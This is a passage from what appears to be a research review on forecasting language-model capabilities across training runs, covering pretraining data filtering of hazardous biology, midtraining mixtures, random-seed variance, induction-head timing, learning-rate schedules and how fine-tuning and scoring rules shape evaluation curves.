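Neither suite measured dangerous capabilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Deep Ignorance*, where they trained several 6.9B models with Pythia's architecture and filtered text about dual-use biology out of the data for some of them. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list they had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. It removed about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% in the final annealing stage. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained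 on 550 billion tokens with the same compute.

The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. In the multiple-choice version, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together and compared the probability it gave to each answer.

| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strictest filter |
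|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 |

Guessing would give about 25% on either version of the biology test. A forecaster who knew only the models' size, compute and general scores would have expected nearly the same biology scores from both. An observational scaling law based on general benchmarks would give the same wrong prediction.

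The team trained one model for each combination of filters, so small differences could be due to chance. But all four combinations scored 6 to 9 points below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version and 10 to 12 points below it on the other version. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on related papers, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge rather than failing to show it.

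The questions test facts, which are only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when testers put it in the prompt, so filtering may matter less for a model that can search for papers.

O'Brien and colleagues note that some frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none has said exactly what it removed, so forecasters can't correct for the filtering. A trend across public models trained on unfiltered data could overstate another model's biological knowledge if its developer filtered strictly, or understate it if the developer added scientific papers.

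### Changes of data within a run

Data also changes within a single training run when developers switch to a new mixture between stages. Any change in a score after a switch reflects both the additional training and the different text.

OLMo 3 trained first on a broad mixture of web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens, of which about 19% were mathematics, 20% code, 14% questions with answers, and 14% instructions and worked reasoning. While developing the recipe, Ettinger and colleagues tried midtraining mixtures weighted heavily towards one kind of ability.

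| Midtraining mixture | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, code, reasoning and some web text | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

Each mixture contained the same number of tokens, less than 2% of what the finished model trained on. Yet the choice of mixture changed the mathematics score by 33 points, more than four times the gap between the finished 7B and 32B models. Someone extrapolating from the pretraining curve could not have predicted the final score without knowing which mixture the developers would choose.

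Even the gap between the 7B and 32B models may not be entirely due to size. The 32B model is a merger of two midtraining runs, and merging raised its mathematics score 1.6 points above one run's score and 2.9 points above the other's.

Short experiments run in pairs separated the effect of new text from that of more training. In one pair, both runs used 5 billion tokens, but the first used only web text and the second mixed in artificial reasoning problems. The second run did better on grade-school mathematics (26.8 against 18.4) and on a coding test (19.5 against 7.9), but slightly worse on general knowledge (53.7 against 55.2). Because the amount of training was the same, the differences come from the data.

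Hazard scores can also change from one training stage to the next. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues, gives scores from before and after an annealing stage of 50 billion tokens, half of them mostly scientific and instructional text. The score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology rose from 38.3 to 43.0, but the score on a version without the multiple-choice format hardly changed, from 36.1 to 36.3. The model may therefore have learned more about answering multiple-choice questions than about biology. Over the same stage, its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 63.0 to 47.1. A forecaster who had only the later checkpoint might conclude that the model had always been poor at this task.

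The data can also change gradually within a stage. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a 7B model whose first 0.99 trillion training tokens were general text in order of increasing lexical complexity. The next 3.2 trillion tokens included a larger share of code and mathematics and were not ordered this way. Midtraining then used 600 billion tokens and extended the context window from 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and finally 256,000. The learning rate for most parameters stayed constant during pretraining, so it can't explain changes in scores over that period. But in the first stage, each later checkpoint had trained on both more text and harder text, and analysis of that run alone can't separate their effects.

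In a trial with a 7B model, the data ordering slightly improved predictions of mathematics, from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte, but worsened predictions of general text by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte. Predictions of code improved much more, although the ZGCM Team caution that the comparison for code wasn't closely matched. The order of the data can therefore change a model's performance even when the number of tokens stays the same.

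Internal measurements are also inconsistent across training stages. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured how far apart a model's internal states were for questions that rely on knowledge and questions that rely on reasoning. Accuracy on both kinds of question rose during training in OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, but the separation between the internal states fell overall in OLMo 3 and rose overall in Apertus. At one stage boundary in Apertus, the separation fell while accuracy rose. With only one run of each model, we can't tell whether the data, the architecture or chance caused the difference between them.

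### Models that grow while they train

The models discussed so far kept a fixed size throughout training. Some researchers instead start with a shallow model and add layers during training, which saves compute. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) began with a four-layer model and repeatedly copied four layers from the middle of the network until it had 36. They compared it with an ordinary 3B model that had 36 layers from the start, and trained both on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

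For a growing model, training compute is a sum over the periods between additions:

C ≈ 6 × (N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + …)

Here N₁ is the model's size during the first period, D₁ is the number of tokens in that period, and so on. Growing the model during training saved an estimated 26% of the training compute. Applying the 6ND rule to just the final size and total tokens would therefore overstate the compute by about a third.

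The two finished models also differed in ability. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model scored about 7 points higher on grade-school mathematics. It was worse at predicting the first words of a document but better after about 1,000 tokens, so it made more use of context. Kapl and colleagues link this to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that it will continue the same way. Strong induction heads formed while the model was still shallow, and copying the layers spread them through the network. Because the finished models had the same depth and training text, the difference came from how they reached that depth.

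Adding layers during training also affected when an ability appeared. In a small image-labelling task, models had to work out each label from examples in the prompt. Models that grew from four layers to twelve learned to do this earlier than models that had twelve layers from the start, and so did models that kept four layers throughout.

A model that grows during training has no within-run slope in the usual sense, because its size and token count increase together. Its curve combines the effects of both, and how much each contributes depends on when developers add layers. Finished small models might be a better guide to such a run than to an ordinary one, since the growing model is their size at first. But at that point it has trained on far fewer tokens than a finished model of the same size, so the two could still differ considerably.

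## When an ability appears in a run, and whether it stays

Premise 4 of the stand-in inference is that a single finished run at each model size shows the typical path of training. Researchers can test this by repeating runs with different random seeds and tracking abilities across checkpoints.

### Success and failure at the same size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of various sizes, with 200 runs at each size that differed only in their seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, with some runs able to handle the longer sums and others mostly failing.

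As the models got larger, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score both rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Most studies train one model per size and usually get a score close to the most common one, so a gradual rise in the chance of success looks like a sudden improvement.

Suppose a successful run scores 80 and a failed one scores 5, and the chance of success rises steadily over four sizes.

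| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most likely score of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 90% | 72.5 | 80 |

If many researchers each trained one model per size, 71% of them would see a single jump from 5 to 80. Of all the researchers, 15% would see that jump between sizes 1 and 2, 34% between 2 and 3, and 23% between 3 and 4. Another 25% would see the score drop at some larger size. A failed run at size 2 would be weak evidence that models of that size lack the ability, since three in ten have it. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a researcher would need nine runs at size 2 and 29 at size 1.

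A model can still be too small to learn a task. In the addition experiment, successful runs appeared quite abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer (a head is one of the parallel units in the attention mechanism). Single-layer models never learned the longer sums, no matter how wide they were. But the most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model must be to learn the task.

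A counting task, with 250 seeds, gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues could pick out one seed whose scores rose smoothly with model size and another whose scores jumped. Over some size ranges, the average score fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some of the reversals other researchers have found across model sizes may have the same cause, since those results usually come from one run per size.

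Scoring answers as right or wrong can create jumps even when the model improves smoothly. To rule this out, the team also scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously as a model improves. The runs still formed two groups with this score.

These were toy models. Repeating the full training of a large language model dozens of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, the 0.5B runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to give a valid answer, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the 1.5B runs scored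 roughly 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence than independent training runs would give, because all runs of each size started from the same trained model and the split mostly concerned the format of the answers.

Larger models don't always depend less on chance. In another toy experiment, models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order, and the test showed which rule a model had learned. Three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently without mastering either rule. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

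### Repeated runs of Pythia

The PolyPythias runs show how much the seed matters in ordinary language-model training, using ten seeds at each of five small sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both were 410M models whose loss had spiked during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the final predictions of these two models also differed far more from those of the other seeds.

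Statistics of the two models' parameters began to look unusual long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from such statistics.

Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

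Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full next-word probabilities, using five of the seeds at each size. They measured the difference between two models, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all words w of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19.

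Until about step 16, the models agreed because they all gave every word nearly the same probability. They became more alike up to step 256, as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, each in its own way, and their predictions moved apart even as all of them improved. After that they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Trott found a similar pattern in preferences between phrases such as "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Runs of larger models with different random seeds agreed earlier and more closely.

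This is encouraging for forecasters, who are mainly interested in large models. But while seeds converged well on common words and on function words such as "the", they converged poorly on rare words. If the same holds in larger models, rare technical knowledge, which matters for some hazards, may vary more from run to run than average scores suggest.

Particular abilities also vary more than averages do. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the first checkpoint at which each PolyPythias run could complete a given prompt. In one task, the model had to finish a string of numbers it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160M and 410M. Seeds of the same size succeeded at different points in training, though larger models tended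 to succeed earlier. They found the same pattern for continuing a numbered list and for working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

The probability of the right answer usually jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To find out why, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right words.

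The team tested each task with a single prompt, although a different prompt for the same task could change when the ability seemed to appear. They also counted an ability as learned only if the final checkpoint still had it, so a run that gained an ability and then lost it would have looked like one that never learned it. One training run per model size is usually a fair guide to average accuracy, but it can easily mislead about whether or when a model gains a particular ability.

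### When induction heads form

Researchers know more about when copying by induction heads appears than about the timing of any other ability. These heads continue patterns from earlier in a text. After "Marie Curie", a second "Marie" makes such a head attend to "Curie". To measure this, researchers show a model a random sequence of tokens twice and record how strongly each head attends, on the second pass, to the token that should come next. A score near 1 means the head attends almost entirely to that token.

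Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied this test to five Pythia runs with 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, some of them trained on the deduplicated data. The best head scored about 0.02 after 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion. All five models made the jump between these two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints in between, so the token counts at which the models made the jump could differ by nearly a factor of two.

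This pattern is a serious problem for matching models on compute. By the 6ND rule, the 70M model had used about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations after 2.1 billion tokens. The 6.9B Pythia model uses that much by about step 10, far too early for it to have learned much. Matching on loss doesn't solve it either. The refitted loss law gives a loss of about 3.5 for the 70M model at 2.1 billion tokens and about 3.1 for the 410M model. The law is only a rough guide this early in training, but the gap is too large for the spacing of the checkpoints to explain.

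The Pythia models may have gained induction together because they share a batch size and a context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence). Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied these settings in GPT-2-style language models. They trained models with 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on a billion tokens of web text and added Pythia models of up to 7B to the analysis. Batch size and context length predicted when induction heads formed, but model size did not have a significant effect. Their formula for the number of tokens is:

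tokens = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the number of sequences in a batch makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps. Each step covers twice as much text, so they form after 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length instead reduces the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed dates, but individual predictions could still be well off because the settings ranged so widely, from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step. For Pythia's settings, the formula predicts induction at about 0.8 billion tokens, which is somewhat early, since Howe found none at 1.07 billion.

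The training text matters too. When Aoyama and colleagues selected text with fewer repeated word pairs, induction heads began to form at about the same time but grew more slowly and ended up weaker. With very little repetition, they never formed. In another experiment, the team used artificial text to control how often a first word recurred and how reliably the same second word followed it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When the same second word followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often the first word recurred.

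The OLMo models are harder to explain. Their early checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, and Aoyama and colleagues left the models out because they expected induction heads to form before the first checkpoint. But Howe found that copying in the first generation of OLMo was still below his threshold at 8 billion tokens and above it by 12 billion. Here he measured copying itself, which can improve later than the attention of a single head. Still, the delay suggests that the formula may not apply to every training recipe.

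Chance seems to have only a modest effect on the timing of induction. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds, and induction appeared at a similar point in training each time. In Howe's toy experiment, 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings took between 5,650 and 7,400 steps to learn to copy.

Some other simple abilities appear at about the same time in models of different sizes. Trott reports that several Pythia models began to distinguish senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", around step 1,000. Larger models kept improving after the smaller ones had levelled off.

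Model size matters more for harder tasks. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained toy transformers of six sizes on eight tasks at once and recorded when accuracy first stayed above 50%. The table gives results for four of the tasks.

| Task | 405,000 parameters | 7.4M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five tokens | step 700 | step 400 | step 400 |
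| Checking the parity of six bits | step 900 | step 3,700 | step 900 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | step 5,700 | step 3,900 | step 2,600 |
| Multiplying one digit by two | step 6,900 | step 4,700 | step 3,400 |

The largest model learned addition and multiplication in about half as many steps as the smallest, even though its peak learning rate was only a third as high. But it had more than 370 times as many parameters, so learning multiplication took about 180 times as much compute. Assuming that an ability appears at a fixed amount of compute would therefore still lead a forecaster to expect it much too early in a larger model. Assuming a fixed number of tokens would come closer, but would place the hard tasks too late.

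### Abilities that fade

Induction can also weaken after it has formed. In Howe's data, the 70M Pythia model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through its run. Someone who tested only that checkpoint might conclude that 70M parameters are too few for strong induction, even though the model had it about 31,000 steps earlier. The score measures only the single best head, so the model's ability to copy may have declined less than the score.

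Small language models can also lose accuracy on ordinary tests. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every PolyPythias size except 410M, and that it dropped most in the smallest models. This is unlikely to be chance, because the figures summarise ten seeds at each size. They link the drop to earlier work on "saturation", which attributes such drops to a small model's internal states having too few dimensions for its output layer. Comparing finished models after such a decline understates what the small ones could do earlier, and so exaggerates the benefit of size.

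Toy models have shown a more complete loss of an ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They gave transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth to label. During training, each character always had the same label and a matching example always appeared in the prompt, so a model could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it.

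Singh and colleagues tested whether models were reading the examples in a prompt or relying on memory by randomly reassigning the labels, so that memory was no help. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined towards chance, while the training loss kept falling. The models had switched from reading the examples to relying on memory. An earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

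Making the models deeper did not consistently prevent or delay the loss, but a penalty on large parameter values seemed to prevent it. The team found early evidence that the two strategies compete for parts of the network. Researchers have since proposed other explanations. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites one based on "strategy coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition.

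Large language models probably do not lose in-context learning in the same way. The toy models had only 1,600 characters to memorise in the main experiment, and the ability faded more slowly when they had more. Ordinary text contains far more rare names and facts than a model can memorise, so reading the context remains useful throughout training. The experiment does show that a model can lose an ability while its training loss is still falling.

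### Longer training and later fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even while the base model keeps improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, scores rose throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

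The learning rate also fell between these checkpoints, which weakens the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller language models, with 15M to 90M parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When the fine-tuning learning rate was high enough, the models with the longest pretraining again ended up worse.

To explain the effect, they added random noise to the parameters of these small models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, but eventually it did not. Larger changes to the parameters made this turning point come earlier. Gentler fine-tuning delayed it, but also limited what the model could learn from the new data.

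This matters for tests that use fine-tuning to elicit dangerous capabilities. A later checkpoint that responds worse to fine-tuning may score lower than an earlier one, so a developer who tests only the finished model could miss the higher score.

The team did not find the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. By then, the 7B model had trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, while the 1B model's decline began at about 2,500. If the ratio of tokens to parameters sets the turning point, a 7B model would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens.

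## Is the same thing measured at every size and checkpoint?

Premise 5 of the stand-in inference is that a test measures the same thing at every model size and every checkpoint. This may not hold even within a single run, because the learning rate and the model's ability to handle the test's format both change during training. A curve from one run can therefore mislead, as practice effects do when psychologists retest the same people.

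### Checkpoints with a high learning rate

In many large training runs, the learning rate climbs quickly to a peak and then falls slowly along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of the peak. Leaving out the short climb, the rate at step t of a run with a planned length of T steps is:

rate = peak × (0.55 + 0.45 × cos(πt / T))

Halfway through the run, the learning rate is still 55% of its peak. If the developer had planned to stop at that step, it would have fallen to 10%. The two models would have the same size and number of training tokens, but the one from the longer run would usually score worse, because a high rate makes large adjustments that speed up early learning but keep the parameters from settling near their best values.

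*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) compares cosine schedules of different lengths. At any given step count, the model whose schedule ended there had the lowest loss, so a checkpoint from partway through a longer schedule understates what a model can achieve in that many steps. Extending the loss curve from the end of a cosine run overstates later gains, because the loss drops there as the learning rate falls, and further training at the low final rate would not sustain that drop.

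The stand-in inference compares finished small models, whose learning rate has already come down, with a large model's checkpoint, whose rate is still high. Even if the other premises held, a developer relying on the finished models would predict a higher score than the checkpoint gets. That forecast is too high if she wants to know what the checkpoint can do as it stands. But the finished models may be the better guide to what it could do after a short annealing run, which a thief with enough computing power could also carry out.

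### The Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute

The learning rate was also central to a dispute about how to divide compute between model size and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power of 0.73. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, which means that size and tokens should each grow by a factor of 3.2 for the same increase in compute. Their Chinchilla model outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

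Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which the OpenAI team had not adjusted to the length of each run. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best division of compute.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using over 900 training runs and models of 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced OpenAI's exponent of 0.88, the value before a correction for batch size. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the exponents for one of their two text collections.

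| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original approach | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

OpenAI left the last layer out of its compute figures, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, the initial climb in the learning rate, lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every size, which for a small model was about as long as the whole run should have been, or longer. The batches were also so large that small models updated their parameters only a few hundred times. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length, but this made little difference.

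Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to OpenAI leaving embedding parameters out of its counts. The embeddings' share of a model's parameters shrinks from large to negligible as models grow. When Pearce and Song used the refitted loss law to simulate 20 models in OpenAI's size range, leaving out the embeddings raised the exponent from 0.51 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the schedule had a much smaller effect, and in the opposite direction from the one Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed.

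Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to how parameters were counted, but Porian and colleagues attribute only about two fifths of it to counting. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected figure and counted the last layer but not the input embeddings. Both teams agree that the schedule was not the main cause. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, although Biderman and colleagues had recommended leaving out the embeddings for most analyses of Pythia. A forecaster who combines published trends therefore has to check what each team counted, especially if the trends include small models.

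The learning rate schedule still matters when a finished model stands in for a checkpoint. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially, including in their larger models. If decay lowers every model's loss by a similar amount, the best size at each level of compute stays the same, and so does the exponent. But a checkpoint taken before decay has a higher loss than a finished model that has gone through it.

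### Annealing a copy of the checkpoint

A developer can make the comparison fairer by annealing a copy of the checkpoint and testing the copy, while the original continues training at its high learning rate. If she keeps the data mixture the same, the copy is roughly the model she would have had if she had planned to stop there.

This is easiest when the main run keeps a constant learning rate until its final stage. Hägele and colleagues trained a 210M model this way, lowering the rate over the last 20% of steps. Its loss matched that of a well-tuned cosine run almost exactly at several training lengths. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, annealing for 10,000 steps, or 5%, was nearly enough to match cosine. A 1B model trained this way on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2 on standard tests, and the cosine version averaged 46.3. Some of the 1B model's scores rose sharply when the rate began to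 fall, but others did not, so a forecaster can't correct the scores of ordinary checkpoints by adding a fixed bonus for annealing.

The cost depends on how many copies the developer anneals. For the Gemstones suite, McLeish and colleagues annealed a copy of each model after every 10 billion tokens, up to 100 billion. Each copy trained for an extra 10% of the tokens it had already seen, so the ten copies of one model needed:

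1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 55 billion tokens

That is more than half the compute used for the first 100 billion tokens. Spacing the copies by doublings takes much less. Copies at 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens need less than 19 billion tokens of annealing in total. The developer can keep halving to add earlier copies, and the total will stay below 20 billion, a fifth of the run. If a 5% annealing period is enough, all these amounts halve.

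Annealed copies save compute for researchers who study scaling, because one long run can replace several shorter ones. Hägele and colleagues estimate that DeepMind could have done the Chinchilla experiments with less than half the compute. But a developer who would have trained only one model anyway needs extra compute for every copy except the last, which can serve as the finished model.

In the Gemstones data, the effect of annealing on the scaling law depended on the fitting method. Finding the best model at each level of compute gave an exponent of 0.50 for ordinary checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens and 0.60 for the annealed copies. Fitting the loss law instead gave 0.70 for both. So the small effect that Porian and colleagues found may not carry over to other sets of models or methods.

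Averaging the parameters of recent checkpoints is an alternative to annealing that requires no extra training. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging lowered the loss considerably, but less than annealing did. A developer could use averages for routine monitoring and anneal a copy of the model when a score nears a level that would change her decisions.

### Format and ability

Annealing lowers the loss, but an annealed checkpoint may still fail to follow a test's instructions. A model partway through pretraining may ramble or invent another question instead of answering, and so score low even if it has the ability being tested.

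*No Second Run* (2026), by a team from SII and Xinxu AI, provides unusually detailed evidence on this problem. The team trained a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token, on 11.8 trillion tokens. They tested 23 checkpoints before and after fine-tuning. The learning rate was constant across these checkpoints, so its schedule can't explain the differences between them.

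The fine-tuning data contained 6.3 billion tokens, almost all split equally among mathematics, science and code, with a little instruction-following data. Because earlier checkpoints were worse at following instructions, the team trained them on the data twice and the later ones once. The table shows scores at the start and end of two stretches of pretraining.

| Tokens so far | Passes through the fine-tuning data | Score without fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
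|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | Two | 61.0 to 60.8 | 65.3 to 66.8 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | One | 64.6 to 65.2 | 70.5 to 72.9 |

Without fine-tuning, the model seemed to have almost stopped improving. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones in both stretches. The two columns of scores come from different sets of tests, so only the trends are comparable. A developer who looked only at the scores without fine-tuning might have ended the run early, or concluded that a hazardous capability had levelled off when it was still growing.

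Fine-tuning also changed how the checkpoints ranked. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the ten later ones. Among the earlier checkpoints, the one that scored best before fine-tuning came third afterwards, and the one that had been sixth came first. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because the later checkpoints' scores before fine-tuning differed by only 1.2 points, and the team fine-tuned each checkpoint with a single seed.

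Giving early checkpoints more fine-tuning reveals more of what they can do, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of later checkpoints, so the team ranked the two groups separately. A single curve would be distorted either way. If every checkpoint gets the same amount of fine-tuning, early ones may still score badly because of the format, but if the amount varies, part of the curve's slope comes from the fine-tuning.

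Fine-tuning on billions of tokens of mathematics can also teach a model new mathematics, so the gains don't all come from eliciting what it already knew. The paper gives a formula for how quickly a model learns during this stage:

score = b + k × log₁₀(n / n₀)

Here n is the amount of fine-tuning data, b is the score after a small first amount n₀, and k is the gain for each tenfold increase in n. The team uses this formula to compare different models, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint starts at 50 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 46 and gains 8. They tie at ten times n₀, and at a hundred times n₀ the second leads by 62 to 58. The order of two checkpoints can therefore depend on how much fine-tuning data the testers use.

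The other remedy in *No Second Run* is to test each checkpoint in several ways and keep the best score. On some tests, the team compared the probabilities of the possible answers, showed the model solved examples first, or told it how to present its answer. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the method that gave the highest score changed during training. A developer who used only one method would have mistaken some of these shifts for changes in programming ability.

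Taking the highest of several scores biases the result upward, because the highest score is often the one with the largest positive error. If four methods worked equally well and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about one point too high on average. The bias shrinks when one method is clearly better than the rest, so it may vary over a training run. For dangerous capabilities, this bias is probably acceptable, since underestimating a hazard is usually worse than overestimating it.

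### How scoring turns steady progress into a jump

The scoring rule can change the shape of a curve even if the test works equally well at every checkpoint. Suppose a model completes a task only if it gets all 20 steps right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Success per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
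|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12.2% |
| 97% | 19.4 | 54.4% |

The number of correct steps rises gradually, while the completion rate seems to rise suddenly. Raising success per step by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the completion rate when starting from 80%, and about 12 points when starting from 97%. On a test with 50 such tasks, a model with 80% success per step has a 56% chance of completing none, so testers could easily conclude that it had no ability.

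In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reports of sudden abilities result from the choice of scoring rule. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right. Abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly in larger models then improved gradually with size. More than 92% of the sudden abilities previously reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, involved one of two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exactly matching answer or only for ranking the correct option first.

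One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper that popularised the idea of emergent abilities, pointed out that a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong. A cyberattack that fails at its last step may likewise do no damage. A sudden jump in that score can therefore still be harmful even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, but their argument suggests looking for warning signs in the steps that lead up to it.

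Harsh scoring explains some sudden improvements but not all, since other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring. Du and colleagues used continuous scores and still saw performance rise sharply once loss fell below a certain level, and Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs still fell into two groups.

An all-or-nothing score doesn't by itself make finished models a poor guide to a training run. If a finished small model and a large model's checkpoint have the same success rate per step, they also have the same completion rate. But if another premise of the comparison fails, such a score magnifies the error. On a 20-step task, if the finished model gets 95% of steps right and the checkpoint 97%, their completion rates are 36% and 54%, so a two-point difference per step becomes an 18-point difference in completion.

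Real tasks also depart from the formula. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 80% to 90%, and its chance of completing the task from about 1% to 12%. A single-step test that gives the agent no chance to correct itself would miss this improvement. Testers who record both partial progress and completed tasks can see which is changing.

### Noise between checkpoints

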